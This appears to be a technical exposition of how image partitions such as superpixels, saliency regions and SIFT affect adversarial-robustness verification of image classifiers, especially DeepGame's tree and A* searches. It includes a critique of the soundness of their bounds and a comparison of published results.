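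**SLIC**, short for simple linear iterative clustering, is a local version of k-means. For an image of N pixels and k requested regions, it places the centres on a grid with spacing S = √(N/k). Each centre competes only for pixels in a window about 2S wide, which keeps the algorithm fast. The distance between a pixel and a centre is

D = √(colour difference² + m² × (distance in pixels / S)²).

After about ten rounds, SLIC attaches small stray fragments to a neighbouring region. This clean-up can remove regions, so the final number may be lower than the requested number, k. The parameter m controls compactness. A large m produces nearly square regions, and a small m lets the borders follow edges in the picture.

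**Quickshift** treats each pixel as a point whose coordinates are its colour and its position. It estimates how densely other points surround each one, then links each point to the nearest point of higher density, unless that point is further away than a set maximum. The links form trees, and each tree is a region. Estimating density over a wider area or allowing longer links usually produces fewer, larger regions. A third parameter sets the importance of colour relative to position. The user can't choose the number of regions directly. Quickshift can link pixels that aren't adjacent, so a region may need splitting into connected pieces afterwards.

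**Felzenszwalb's method** starts with every pixel as its own region and merges neighbours. It lists all pairs of adjacent pixels in order of colour difference, smallest first. For each pair in different regions, C₁ and C₂, it merges the regions if the difference w satisfies

w ≤ the smaller of h(C₁) + κ/|C₁| and h(C₂) + κ/|C₂|.

Here |C| is the number of pixels in a region, and h(C) is the difference at the last merge that formed it, or zero for a single pixel. A large κ favours large regions. Most implementations also blur the image slightly at the start and merge regions below a minimum size into neighbouring ones at the end.

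The toy image shows how sensitive this rule can be to a small change in one pixel. Suppose κ = 0.21, with no blurring or minimum size. Pixels 1 and 2 differ by 0.2, so they merge, and so do pixels 3 and 4. The next pair is 2 and 4, which differ by 0.3. The limit for each row is 0.2 + 0.21/2 = 0.305, so the rows merge and the whole image becomes one region. If pixel 4 is darkened from 0.40 to 0.38, the difference between pixels 2 and 4 rises to 0.32, and the limit for the bottom row falls to 0.18 + 0.105 = 0.285. The rows then stay separate, and the image has two regions.

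### Segmentation by a trained network

A semantic segmentation network scores every category, such as road, sky or cat, at each pixel and labels the pixel with the highest-scoring one. Each pixel has exactly one label, so grouping pixels by label gives a partition like that of the cat picture in Example 1. Two cats in one picture would form a single region, but one can split each category into connected pieces and merge tiny fragments into their neighbours.

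These regions are the easiest to interpret, and they suit questions such as whether a classifier depends on the background. They also require a second network, usually trained on images with a label for every pixel. If that network mistakes a cat's ear for grass, a proof about the "grass" region is still correct for the pixels in it, but the region's name is wrong, and a reader might conclude that the ear was held fixed when it was allowed to change.

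Segmentation networks also have adversarial examples, so a small change to an image can alter many pixel labels at once. The certified segmentation method of Fischer and colleagues guarantees that some labels will not change, but it can abstain at other pixels, and a partition would still have to assign those pixels to a region.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Connected regions? | Colour channels | Effect of a small image change |
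|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | None | Yes | Usually together | None |
| Saliency ranking | Confidence scores for many altered images | Often not | Can be separate | Pixels with similar scores swap regions |
| SIFT with largest weight | None | Not always | Together | Weak keypoints appear or disappear |
| SLIC | None | Yes, after clean-up | Together | Mostly moves borders |
| Quickshift | None | Not always | Together | A changed link moves a whole branch |
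| Felzenszwalb's method | None | Yes | Together | Large regions merge or split |
| Segmentation network | None, but needs a second network | Not always | Together | Labels can change over large areas |

### Checking the regions

Before certifying, one should confirm that every dimension appears in exactly one region. A reliable check joins the regions' lists of dimensions, sorts the result and compares it with the full list. Adding up the region sizes isn't enough, because on the toy image {1, 2} and {2, 3} have four entries in total, but pixel 2 appears twice and pixel 4 is missing.

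Leaving a pixel out of every region is more dangerous than including it twice, because a region-by-region search would never change that pixel and could report a lower bound larger than the true safe radius. A duplicated pixel only slows such a search, but it makes other calculations wrong. For example, the linear rules in the previous section would count its weight twice.

The next check is that no region is empty. It also helps to report the number and sizes of the regions the software actually produced, since smaller regions tend to have larger radii. For CIFAR-10, Goli and Farnia report 250 SLIC regions per image with an average of 10.7 pixels each. These figures can't both be right, because a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so 250 regions would average 4.1 pixels, and an average of 10.7 implies about 96 regions. Perhaps SLIC returned far fewer regions than requested. Their ImageNet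 figures, 1,000 regions of about 50 pixels, are consistent with a 224×224 image.

### Freezing or recomputing the partition

If the partition only guides a search or specifies which pixels may change, the classifier never uses it, so it should be computed once from the original image and kept for every altered image. Recomputing it partway would change the property being certified. In the Felzenszwalb example, an attacker who began with the whole image as one region would be confined to a single row after darkening pixel 4 by 0.02.

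If the classifier itself uses the regions, for instance by averaging the pixels in each one, a deployed version has to compute them from the image it receives, which an attacker may already have changed. A proof that keeps the original image's superpixels would therefore describe a classifier that can't be used in practice. A uniform grid avoids this problem because its regions are the same for every image.

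Goli and Farnia prove one guarantee for fixed partitions and another for partitions that depend on the image. The second requires the averaging operation to change gradually, meaning that the difference between any two images' averaging matrices is at most ρ times the distance between the images. This guarantee gives a positive radius only if ρ is less than 1.

Superpixels can't meet this condition. Somewhere between 0.40 and 0.38, pixel 4 of the toy image reaches a threshold where one region becomes two. Images on either side of the threshold can be arbitrarily close together, but their averaging matrices differ by a fixed amount. An image has only finitely many possible partitions, so the averaging matrix has to jump whenever the partition changes. If pixel values can vary continuously, the condition therefore holds only when every image has the same partition.

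Randomized smoothing avoids this problem. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to any base classifier, so the base classifier can include both the segmentation and the averaging. The guarantee then requires no assumption about ρ, provided that the system computes the regions separately from each noisy copy.

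## Searching region by region for bounds on the safe radius

A program can use a partition to organise its search for adversarial examples. Wu and colleagues treat the search as a two-player game and run it in a program called DeepGame. Any adversarial example found during play gives an upper bound on the safe radius, and an exhaustive search of smaller changes is meant to give a lower bound. The upper bounds on the whole-image radius are sound, but the lower bounds depend on a theorem whose condition almost never holds for images of realistic size when there is an adversarial example to find.

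Wicker and colleagues introduced the game as an attack. In their version, Player I picks a SIFT keypoint, and Player II picks pixels and decides whether to brighten or darken them. Player II can cooperate, oppose Player I or choose at random. In the experiments, each move set the chosen pixels to their highest or lowest value. Wu and colleagues replaced the keypoints with a partition, dropped the random Player II and added algorithms for lower bounds.

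### How one game runs

The user chooses a norm, a search distance d and a step size τ. The game then repeats four steps, starting from the original image:

1. Player I picks a region.
2. Player II picks one dimension in that region and raises or lowers it by τ, stopping at 0 or 1 if the step would go further.
3. The network classifies the changed image.
4. If the image is adversarial or lies further than d from the original, the game ends. Otherwise Player I picks again.

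The score is the distance between the original image and the final one. Player II always plays to minimize the score. Player I plays to minimize it when the program is estimating the safe radius and to maximize it when the program is estimating feature robustness.

In the toy image, with τ = 0.1, L2 distance and the two rows as regions, cooperating players lower each top pixel by 0.3 and raise each bottom pixel by 0.2, which takes ten moves. Both rows then sum to 1.0, so the label flips, and the score is √0.26, or about 0.51. The true safe radius is 0.5, but reaching it requires changing each pixel by 0.25, which is not a multiple of 0.1.

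If the players compete, Player I picks the top row every time. Player II can do no better than lower both top pixels by 0.5, which gives a score of 0.71. This equals the feature robustness of the two-row partition. As noted earlier, though, on some networks Player I can raise the score above the largest regional radius by switching regions halfway.

The rules as defined let Player II raise a pixel by τ, lower it again and repeat this forever, although Wu argues that every game must end. An implementation therefore needs to limit the number of moves or forbid moves that undo earlier ones. The rest of this section assumes that it forbids such moves.

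### What changes with the partition

The images that the game can reach form a *τ-grid*, which consists of all images within distance d whose dimensions each differ from the original by a whole number of steps. Cooperating players can reach any of these images because Player I can pick the region containing the dimension to be changed before each step. The best cooperative score is therefore the distance to the nearest adversarial grid point, whatever the partition. On the toy image, this score is 0.51 whether the regions are rows, columns or four single pixels.

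Changing the partition requires replacing only the function that takes an image and returns a list of regions with the dimensions in each. The rules, search algorithms and proof for the safe radius stay the same. The proof needs every dimension to appear in some region, but it doesn't matter which one. Huang accordingly remarks in the lecture slides *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that a uniform partition is enough and that the regions need not come from any particular extraction method.

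Grouping doesn't reduce the number of possible changes either. Each of the 784 dimensions of a 28×28 digit image can go up or down, so there are 1,568 single moves. With ten regions, Player I chooses a region and Player II then chooses among about 157 moves within it, but the total across regions is still 1,568. Grouping also adds states to the game, which has one state for each grid point and another for each combination of grid point and region, so ten regions make eleven states per grid point.

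The partition affects the order in which a program explores. After ten trial games, one in each region, the program has some evidence about which regions are fragile. Without regions, it would need 1,568 trials to sample every first move once. A good partition can therefore lead the program to a close adversarial example sooner.

For feature robustness, as explained earlier, the partition also changes the answer.

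### Upper bounds from Monte Carlo tree search

DeepGame looks for close adversarial examples with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plays many random games and gradually concentrates on moves that led to good results. It stores the moves as a tree, with the original image at the root. Each node records how many games have passed through it, the sum of their scores and the best image found so far.

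Each round starts at the root and moves down to a leaf. On the way, the program gives every child of the current node the weight

d × (visits to child) / (sum of child's scores) + √(2 ln(visits to parent) / (visits to child)).

The first term is d divided by the child's average score, so it favours moves that have led to short distances. The second term favours moves the program has seldom tried. The program then picks a child at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

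Suppose d = 1, and the program has played four games in region A with an average score of 0.5 and one game in region B with a score of 0.8. Region A gets 2.00 + 0.90 = 2.90, and region B gets 1.25 + 1.79 = 3.04. Although B's only result was worse, the program is slightly more likely to try B next because one game is little evidence.

At the leaf, the program adds every possible next move to the tree and plays a random game from each. It then passes the scores back up to the root. The search can stop after a time limit or after a set number of rounds without improvement.

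Every adversarial example found this way gives a valid upper bound on the whole-image radius, but a game that ends outside the neighbourhood gives no bound. Random games can also be slow when the steps are small. If moves pick dimensions at random and mostly land on different ones, the L2 distance grows only with the square root of the number of moves. With τ = 0.01, a hundred such moves reach an L2 distance of only about 0.1 from the original image.

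The same procedure can fail for feature robustness. In a random game, Player I also moves at random, which may help Player II. On the toy image, a game that starts in the top row can move into the bottom row and end at the adversarial example with a score of 0.51. If the games that start in the bottom row also end there, the program reports 0.51 as an upper bound on a quantity whose true value is 0.71. Wu states that the intermediate results are upper bounds, but treats the competitive case in the proof as similar to the cooperative one and doesn't address random moves by Player I.

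A search can avoid the problem by keeping each random game inside a single region, taking the shortest distance found for each region, and reporting the largest of these. Wu's description of the experiments is consistent with this procedure, since the program updates an upper bound for every region and takes the maximum.

### Lower bounds from A* search

DeepGame computes lower bounds in the cooperative game with A*, a search algorithm best known for finding shortest routes. A* keeps a list of partly explored routes and always extends the one with the lowest estimated total length. The estimate is the distance already covered plus a *heuristic*, a guess at the distance remaining. If the estimate never exceeds the true total, the first complete route that A* selects is the shortest.

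Wu and colleagues base the heuristic on Lipschitz constants. At a grid point, the remaining distance is at least

margin / (L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the winning class's score and L₂ is the largest constant among the other classes. At the original toy image under L2, each row sum has a constant of √2, so the heuristic gives 1.0 / 2.83 = 0.35. This is a correct lower bound, though looser than the 0.5 from the certificate described earlier, because it assumes that both scores can change at their full rates at once.

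The heuristic never overestimates the distance from the *current* image to an adversarial one. But the score is the distance from the *original* image, and under L2 the two parts of a bent route add up to more than the straight-line distance. Suppose the players lower pixel 1 of the toy image by 0.3 in three moves. The margin is now 0.7, so the estimate is 0.3 + 0.7/2.83 = 0.55. They can still reach the adversarial example at distance 0.51 from the original, so the estimate is too high, and A* is no longer guaranteed to find the nearest adversarial grid point first. The same problem arises under L∞. Under L1 the estimate is valid because every move increases the total by τ, so the distances add up.

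A related error affects how DeepGame turns the depth of the tree into a lower bound. According to the description of the algorithm, all images reached in the same number of moves are equally far from the original. This is true under L1 but not under L2 or L∞. For example, four moves of 0.1 that all change the same pixel give a distance of 0.4 under both L2 and L∞. If they change four different pixels, the distance is only 0.2 under L2 and 0.1 under L∞.

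Under L2, once a program has checked all the images within t moves, the nearest unchecked grid point is √(t+1) × τ from the original, provided t + 1 is no larger than the number of dimensions. For t = 4 and τ = 0.01, that distance is 0.022, less than half the 0.05 obtained by adding the lengths of the five moves. Establishing even this small bound for a 784-pixel digit requires classifying roughly 250 billion images.

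A simple way to fix both errors is to drop the heuristic and explore the grid points in order of their distance from the original image. This works if no move can undo an earlier one, because the distance then never falls. The search will be slower, but the next distance in the queue is always a valid lower bound for the grid.

### Lower bounds from alpha-beta pruning

In the competitive game, the players have opposing goals. DeepGame uses alpha-beta pruning, a standard chess algorithm that skips moves that cannot affect the result. Alpha is the best score Player I can already secure, and beta is the lowest score Player II has found in the region under examination. Once beta is no higher than alpha, Player I cannot do better by choosing that region, so the program stops examining it.

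The cat picture in Example 1 shows the saving. In the simple variant, where Player I keeps to one region, suppose the program has finished searching the trees and found that flipping the label takes four changed pixels. It then searches the cat and finds an adversarial example with three. Player I already prefers the trees, so the program doesn't need to check whether two pixels in the cat would be enough. It moves on to the grass, finds that flipping the label there takes five, and returns five.

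If a time limit stops the program before it examines every region, the largest value among the finished regions is still a lower bound on feature robustness in this variant, because further regions cannot lower the maximum. The program can also cut off long games and score them by the image's current distance from the original. That score is never too high, because later moves cannot reduce this distance.

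### From grid points to all images

The lower bounds so far cover only grid points, and an adversarial example could lie between them. Suppose a network changes its label only when pixel 1 is lowered by 0.03 to 0.07. A search with τ = 0.1 checks reductions of 0 and 0.1 and finds no label change, but the safe radius is 0.03.

The theory closes such gaps by placing a ball around each grid point. Rounding every dimension of an image to the nearest grid value changes each one by at most τ/2. If n dimensions can change, the rounded image is therefore within

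½(nτᵖ)^(1/p)

of the original one under the Lp norm. Balls of this radius around the grid points cover everything between them. Wu and colleagues give the same figure as the error of the method. If every covering ball has the right property, the true safe radius should lie at most this far below the distance to the nearest adversarial grid point.

| Norm | Error | 784 dimensions, τ = 0.01 | 78-dimension region, τ = 0.01 |
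|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | nτ/2 | 3.92 | 0.39 |
| L2 | √n × τ/2 | 0.14 | 0.044 |
| L∞ | τ/2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The figures for the 78-dimension region describe the error in a radius that applies only when the other 706 dimensions stay fixed. Dividing a digit image into ten regions therefore doesn't shrink the error for the whole image.

The covering also has a small gap at the edge of the neighbourhood. If d = 0.09 and τ = 0.1, the only grid point within d is the original image, and its ball covers changes of up to 0.05 in a single pixel. A change of 0.08 rounds to a grid point outside the neighbourhood, so it is left uncovered. To cover everything within distance d, the program has to include grid points up to one ball radius further out.

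### When the error guarantee applies

The property that each grid point needs is that its label speaks for its whole ball. If the grid point is correctly classified, every image in its ball must be correctly classified too. Wu and colleagues call such a point a *misclassification aggregator*, because a misclassified image anywhere in the ball implies that the point itself is misclassified. To check this, they compare the covering radius with the Lipschitz certificate at each grid point:

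½(nτᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ margin / (L₁ + L₂).

By the theorem, if this holds at every grid point, the distance to the nearest adversarial grid point differs from the safe radius by at most the error in the table.

For most images, the two parts of the theorem contradict each other. Neighbouring grid points differ by one step in one dimension, so they are τ apart under any of the three norms. The covering radius is nτ/2 under L1, which is at least τ in two or more dimensions. Under L2 it is √n × τ/2, which is at least τ in four or more. In these cases, a grid point's neighbours lie inside its covering ball.

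Suppose that every grid point is a misclassification aggregator. The original image is correctly classified, so everything in its ball is too, including the grid points one step away. The same then holds for everything in the balls around those points, which contain the grid points two steps away. Repeating the argument shows that no grid point in the neighbourhood is adversarial. The balls also cover the space between grid points, so nothing in the covered area is adversarial.

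The condition can therefore hold everywhere only if there is no adversarial example. If the search finds an adversarial grid point, the condition fails somewhere, so the theorem doesn't apply to the distance the search returns.

In the toy image, for example, the covering radius under L2 with τ = 0.1 is 0.1, and the condition requires a margin of at least 0.283 at every grid point. A single move changes the margin by 0.1, so play that goes from a margin of 1.0 to a flipped label has to pass through grid points with margins of 0.2 and 0.1, which don't meet the condition.

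A finer grid doesn't help, because the required margin and the size of a move shrink together. With τ = 0.01, the required margin falls to 0.0283, but each move changes the margin by only 0.01, so some grid points have margins of 0.02 and 0.01, which are too small.

A passage in Wu's thesis suggests where the mistake came from. It describes twice the covering radius as the distance between neighbouring grid points, but that length is the diagonal of a grid cell. For a 784-dimensional image of a digit under L2 with τ = 0.01, the diagonal is 0.28, or 28 times the distance between neighbouring points.

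An estimate can still be accurate even though the theorem fails. On the toy image with τ = 0.1, the nearest adversarial grid point is at 0.51 and the safe radius is 0.5, a difference well within the nominal error of 0.1. The estimate is close because the toy classifier has a flat boundary. For the network whose classification flips only when pixel 1 has fallen by 0.03 to 0.07, the same grid misses the change.

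In practice, the condition may not be checked. Wu notes that tight Lipschitz constants are hard to estimate, and uses a chosen step size, assuming that some constant exists. A lower bound obtained this way covers only the images on the grid until someone finds valid constants and compares the margins with them to certify all the images in between.

### Why L∞ is different

Under L∞, the covering balls are cubes that extend τ/2 from their centres in every dimension. Neighbouring grid points are τ away, so they lie outside the cube, and a correct grid point can be next to an adversarial one without contradiction. The same is true under L1 if only one dimension can change, and under L2 if at most three can.

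Suppose a classifier depends only on pixel 1 and changes its label once that pixel has decreased by 0.26. With τ = 0.1, the grid point at a decrease of 0.2 is classified correctly, as is its whole cube, which ends at 0.25. The next grid point, at 0.3, is adversarial. The search therefore returns 0.3, which differs from the true radius of 0.26 by 0.04, within the guaranteed error of 0.05.

Even here, the published Lipschitz condition fails. If the margin is the distance to the flip, the two Lipschitz constants add up to 1 and every grid point needs a margin of 0.05. The correct point at 0.2 has a margin of 0.06 and passes. The adversarial point at 0.3 has a margin of only 0.04, in favor of the wrong class, and fails. Both would pass only if the flip were at exactly 0.25. Checking only the correctly classified grid points fixes this, because the error argument doesn't rely on the balls around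 the others.

With that correction, the L∞ guarantee can apply, but it rarely does for images. For a linear classifier at the last correct grid point before the label flips, one move lowers the margin by τ times the absolute weight of a single dimension. Between the centre of a cube and its worst corner, the margin falls by τ/2 times the sum of all the absolute weights. If the whole cube is correct and the next move still flips the label, that dimension must carry at least half the total weight. In the toy image each pixel carries a quarter, so the condition fails. In a digit with hundreds of relevant pixels, one pixel is very unlikely to carry half.

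The guarantee doesn't extend to L0 either, because a finer grid no longer brings every image close to a grid point. An image with every dimension halfway between two grid values differs from every grid point in all n dimensions, however small τ is. Wu gives a different reason, that the Lipschitz inequality no longer holds when distance is a count of changed dimensions. But the inequality does hold for values between 0 and 1, since changing k dimensions gives an L1 distance of at most k.

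### A safety test that remains valid

The argument that undermines the error guarantee also provides a sound test of whether a radius r is safe. A program takes all the grid points within r plus one covering radius of the original image and checks that each has the correct label and a margin large enough to guarantee that label throughout its ball. If they all pass, there is no adversarial example within r. If a point has the correct label but its margin is too small, the result is unknown. A misclassified point gives an upper bound on the safe radius equal to its distance from the original image.

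On the toy image with L2 and τ = 0.01, this test can prove a radius of 0.475, while the Lipschitz heuristic applied only at the original image gives 0.35. The test can prove a larger radius because it measures the margin again at each grid point, which removes the assumption that the margin falls at the maximum rate all the way out from the original image.

The nearest adversarial grid point is at 0.5, so the safe radius lies between 0.475 and 0.5. This interval is 0.025 wide, which is more than the grid's nominal error of 0.01. The width depends on the network and on how tight the Lipschitz constants are, and it is known only after the test has run.

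The test takes a lot of computation even for four pixels. About 27 million grid points lie within the required distance, minus those that the limits on pixel values exclude. Wu and colleagues prove that the time to solve the game is polynomial in d/τ but exponential in the number of dimensions. They estimate that the tree of possible games has about 1000²⁰ nodes for small images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for ImageNet photographs.

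For a 784-pixel digit with τ = 0.01, the covering radius under L2 is 0.14. If the original image has a large enough margin, the ball around it is enough to prove a safe radius of 0.14, and the program doesn't need to check any other grid point. To prove a larger radius, it has to check all of the roughly 10²⁴⁹ images in which 196 pixels have changed by one grid step, because each is exactly 0.14 from the original.

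Restricting the test to one region makes the problem much smaller, but a region of 78 dimensions, with a covering radius of 0.044, still has more than 10²³ grid points that change 19 pixels by one step each. A complete test is realistic only for regions of a few pixels or for very coarse grids, and coarse grids require large margins because their covering balls are large.

### Searching only some of the regions

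The search can save time by skipping regions that seem unimportant, such as the background or the lowest-ranked pixels in a saliency map. Skipping them affects upper and lower bounds differently.

An upper bound on the safe radius found by searching one region, such as the cat in a photo, is also an upper bound for the whole image, because an adversarial example that changes only the cat is still an adversarial example for the image.

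If a program skips a region, its lower bound on the safe radius is not guaranteed to hold for the whole image. The two-pixel adversarial example in Example 1 spans two regions. A program that skips one of them could correctly prove that no two-pixel change to the remaining regions flips the label, but that claim would be false for the whole image. The result is a lower bound on the region-restricted radius for the union of the regions the program searched.

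Feature robustness is a maximum over regions, so the effect is reversed. If the program leaves out the grass, the largest regional radius it can find is four pixels, from the trees. Four is a lower bound on the true value of five, but not an upper bound.

A search can also miss regions by accident. Sampling from the Gaussian mixture of Wicker and colleagues favours pixels near strong keypoints, so a search with a time limit may never try a pixel in a corner far from them. Such a search can't support a lower bound for the whole image.

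## How the choice of regions changed the search results

Published tests of DeepGame and its predecessor, SafeCV, give only weak evidence that the choice of regions affects the search results. Both tools find adversarial examples, often close to the original image, but most comparisons change the search algorithm, the network or the settings along with the regions. The one study that changed almost only the regions found little difference.

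### How far apart the bounds were

Wu and colleagues ran both of DeepGame's cooperative searches on an image of a 4 from MNIST, a standard set of 28×28 handwritten digits. They used saliency regions and L2 distance. After a few iterations, the upper bound was 2.84, almost 240 times the lower bound of 0.012.

A change of 2.84 is about as large as turning eight pixels from black to white. The lower bound, 0.012, is about three of the 256 grey levels that MNIST uses for each pixel. It covers little more than changing one pixel by three levels or nine pixels by one level each. Even for these small changes, the bound is not a proof, because it covers only images on the search grid.

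The gap between the two bounds is also wide enough to hide any effect of the regions. The A* search considers every possible move regardless of the regions, so a better partition could narrow the gap only by lowering the upper bound. Even if it lowered that bound from 2.84 to 2.0, the two bounds would still differ by a factor of more than 160.

A search can reach a definite answer when the moves are coarse and the radius is tiny. On each of two digits, Wicker and colleagues' program SafeCV found an adversarial example that changed two pixels in fewer than 50 iterations, and they confirmed that no one-pixel change allowed in the game would work. Each move set a pixel to black or white, so ruling out one-pixel changes takes at most 1,568 classifications.

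### Opening more regions to change

Wu and colleagues then divided the image of the 4 into ten saliency regions and let the players change only some of them. They started with two regions, chosen from those with the fewest dimensions, and added more until the players could change all ten. Every run had the same budget of 10 tree-search iterations and 1,000 A* iterations. The gap between the bounds widened as the players could change more regions.

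This experiment varied how much of the image could change while keeping the number of regions in the partition at ten. Each run therefore estimated a different region-restricted radius. Allowing more regions to change can only reduce that radius or leave it the same, so a falling lower bound may reflect a smaller radius, a shallower search or both, while a rising upper bound can only come from a less successful search.

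A fixed number of A* iterations covers a smaller share of a larger search space. When the search can change all 784 pixels, up to 1,568 images lie one step from the original, so 1,000 iterations may not be enough to expand them all. When it can change only 157 pixels, there are at most 314 such images, and the search can expand them all with most of its iterations left.

DeepGame also wasted some of its search time on duplicate images. Zhang points out in *Safety Evaluation of Attention Models for Image Classification Problems* (2022) that the original A* code treated an image as new each time it was reached by a different order of moves. For example, single-step changes to five different pixels can be made in 120 orders. After Zhang removed the duplicates, the search reached higher lower bounds within the same 30 minutes on several randomly chosen images.

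### Ten regions on a ship and a road sign

For feature robustness, Wu and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 ship photograph mentioned earlier and numbered its ten saliency regions from most to least influential. The L2 upper bound, the largest of the ten regional bounds, fell from 2.38 after the first iteration to 1.94 after the second and 1.75 after the third.

Region 4 had the largest upper bound at first, then region 8, then region 9. Wu and colleagues describe each as the most robust region found so far, but a region can also have the largest upper bound because the search has explored it least. The order was still changing when the run stopped, so three iterations weren't enough to identify the most robust region.

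The paper gives inconsistent lower bounds for the ship. One passage gives 0.48 as the distance at which at least one region is still robust. In another, the lower bound for region 4 rises from 0.42 to 0.56 over three iterations. If region 4 is safe up to 0.56, then feature robustness is at least 0.56, and 0.48 is wrong or out of date; it may be an intermediate value. Wu's thesis repeats both passages without resolving the inconsistency. The range from 0.42 to 1.75 fits every version if the lower bounds, which come from a grid search, also hold between grid points.

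The ship's whole-image radius is smaller than 1.75. In regions 1, 2 and 3, changing a single dimension was enough to flip the label. One dimension can change by at most 1, so the whole-image L2 radius is at most 1.0.

Saliency regions tend to widen this difference because they concentrate the influential dimensions in the first few regions, and feature robustness is then set by the strongest of the remaining regions. If dozens of dimensions can each flip the label alone, a partition that spreads them out could put one in every region, and feature robustness would then be at most 1.0 for the same network and photograph.

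The other example is a 48×48 image of a "speed limit 70" sign from GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset. Changing one pixel flipped the label in each of regions 1 to 5, and region 1 had an adversarial example at an L1 distance of about 0.79. In at least one region, the tree search found no adversarial example within the search distance. Wu and colleagues conclude that this region is robust, although a failed random search doesn't prove it. Even if the region is robust, the L1 radius for the whole image is at most about 0.79 because of the adversarial example in region 1.

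Region size had a clearer effect on running time. According to Wu and colleagues, an iteration took seconds to minutes with small regions and could take hours with large ones.

### SIFT and saliency in the 2018 comparison

Wu and colleagues also compared DeepGame's attacks with those of other tools, using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a ten-minute limit. The table gives the average number of pixels each tool changed to produce an adversarial example. DeepGame takes its saliency method from L0-TRE, the tool of Ruan and colleagues. DLV, an earlier verification tool, ran in a mode that uses SIFT. Carlini and Wagner's attack doesn't use regions.

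| Tool | How it chooses pixels | Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | Saliency regions | A* with an enlarged heuristic | 6.11 | 2.86 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Gradients | Optimisation | 7.07 | 3.52 |
| L0-TRE | Saliency ranking | Parallel tests of altered images | 10.85 | 2.62 |
| DLV | SIFT | Monte Carlo tree search | 13.02 | 3.52 |
| SafeCV | SIFT | Monte Carlo tree search | 27.96 | 9.19 |

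DeepGame changed less than a quarter as many pixels as SafeCV on MNIST and less than a third as many on CIFAR-10. The two tools also search differently, so these results don't show that saliency caused the difference. SafeCV relied on random games, while DeepGame used A* search with an enlarged heuristic. Enlarging the heuristic directs the search towards images that the network classifies with less confidence, but it removes the guarantee of finding the nearest adversarial example.

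The other rows show how much the search can matter. DLV and SafeCV both used SIFT, but SafeCV changed more than twice as many pixels. DeepGame and L0-TRE both used saliency. DeepGame did much better on MNIST but slightly worse on CIFAR-10, where it took 5.12 seconds per image and L0-TRE took 0.25.

The tools also used different settings. On CIFAR-10, SafeCV used an option called "white manipulation", which presumably only turns pixels white, while DeepGame could increase or decrease pixel values. DeepGame stopped searching at an L0 distance of 30, and the averages include only images for which a tool found an adversarial example. This limit probably excluded few MNIST images, since DeepGame's distances on MNIST had a standard deviation of only 2.48, but the table doesn't give each tool's failure rate.

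With the same kind of regions, SafeCV did two to three times better in its original tests than in the later comparison by Wu and colleagues. Wicker and colleagues report an average of 14.1 changed dimensions on MNIST with a one-minute limit, about half the later figure. Their CIFAR-10 average is 9 dimensions, or about three pixels, because each SafeCV move alters all three colour channels of a pixel. Wu and colleagues report an average of 9.19 pixels. The later comparison used different networks, images and settings, and such differences could account for much of the gap between SafeCV and DeepGame.

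SafeCV needed even smaller changes on a traffic-light classifier that had won a competition run by the dashboard-camera company Nexar. Over 1,000 images, it changed an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 dimensions and took 0.3 seconds per image. On the 500 images not already classified as green, it always changed the answer to green, altering an average of 3.23 dimensions, or about one pixel. The random search found such a pixel quickly among 12,544, which suggests that there are many of them. If so, other regions would probably have worked too. The DeepGame paper repeats these figures rather than measuring them again.

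Wicker and colleagues also tested an adversarial image in the physical world by printing an altered photograph of traffic lights and photographing the print from several angles and distances. An object-recognition network still misclassified the lights as ovens, television screens or microwaves. They link this to SIFT's insensitivity to scale and rotation, but they didn't repeat the test with pixels chosen another way, so SIFT may not have contributed to the result.

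### The same search with different regions

Zhang comes closest to a controlled comparison. The study tested three networks on 43 GTSRB images, one from each class, shrunk to 24×24 pixels. One network was ordinary, and the other two had attention, a mechanism that lets a network give more weight to some parts of an image than to others. Attention played no role in drawing the regions.

For each network and image, Zhang ran the same tree search with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 saliency regions, and separately compared 10 saliency regions with SIFT regions. All runs used L2 distance and moves that set a value to 0 or 1. Zhang compared the upper bounds after equal numbers of node expansions.

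Saliency gave a lower upper bound than SIFT on slightly more images for two of the three networks, while SIFT did slightly better for the third. Among the saliency partitions, two regions most often gave the lowest upper bound, but for the attention networks ten regions did about as well. With the default ten saliency regions, one attention network had the lowest upper bound on 49% of images, the other on 29%, and the ordinary network on 22%. These shares changed only slightly when the number of regions changed or SIFT replaced saliency.

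DeepGame's random games may explain why the regions mattered so little. When the regions are equal in size and both players choose at random, every dimension is equally likely to be selected, whether there are two regions or ten. The partition then affects only the stored tree, which stays shallow. Zhang found that most searches came close to their final bound in the first few iterations, before the tree could have had much influence. By contrast, SafeCV's random games are more likely to select strong SIFT keypoints and the pixels around them.

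The slight advantage of two regions may come from Zhang's use of node expansions to measure the search budget. When Player II is about to move, expanding a node creates a new image for every possible move in the chosen region, and the program plays three random games from each image. For a 24×24 colour image split into two regions, one expansion can create up to 1,728 new images and start 5,184 games. With ten regions, it creates about 346 images and starts about 1,040 games. For the same number of expansions, the search therefore had up to five times as many chances to find an adversarial example with two regions as with ten.

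The results also give only the number of wins, so an improvement of 0.001 counts as much as an improvement of 1. Zhang considers the sample too small for statistical conclusions. If two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 15 would occur in about one of every 15 comparisons on 43 images.

Regions based on attention have not been tested here. One could rank pixels by attention weight and split the ranking into groups, as with saliency. But each weight applies to a position inside the network, which may cover a block of input pixels, so the regions would be coarser. They would also differ between networks.

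### Optical flow as a choice of regions

Wu extends the game to video with optical flow, which assigns each pixel an arrow showing its apparent movement from one frame to the next. Player I picks a pair of neighbouring frames, so a region here is a step in time instead of a group of pixels. Player II then changes the arrows between those frames, and the program converts the altered arrows back into frames and classifies the new video.

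Wu tested this on UCF101, a dataset of short videos of human actions, with a network that analyses individual frames and then their sequence. A gradient-guided search produced the upper bounds, and A* produced the lower bounds.

| Video | Lower bound (L2) | Upper bound (L2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer throw | 52.95 | 5,670.31 | 107 |
| Floor gymnastics | 146.61 | 2,100.45 | 14 |

These distances are between sets of arrows, so they aren't comparable with distances between images. The lower bounds also have a theoretical gap. The proof limits how fast the network's output changes as the frames change, but the grid measures changes in the arrows, and Wu doesn't work out how changes in the frames relate to changes in the arrows.

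The lower bounds rose faster when fewer arrow values were allowed to change, as they did for the digit. Wu didn't compare optical flow with any other way of dividing the same videos.

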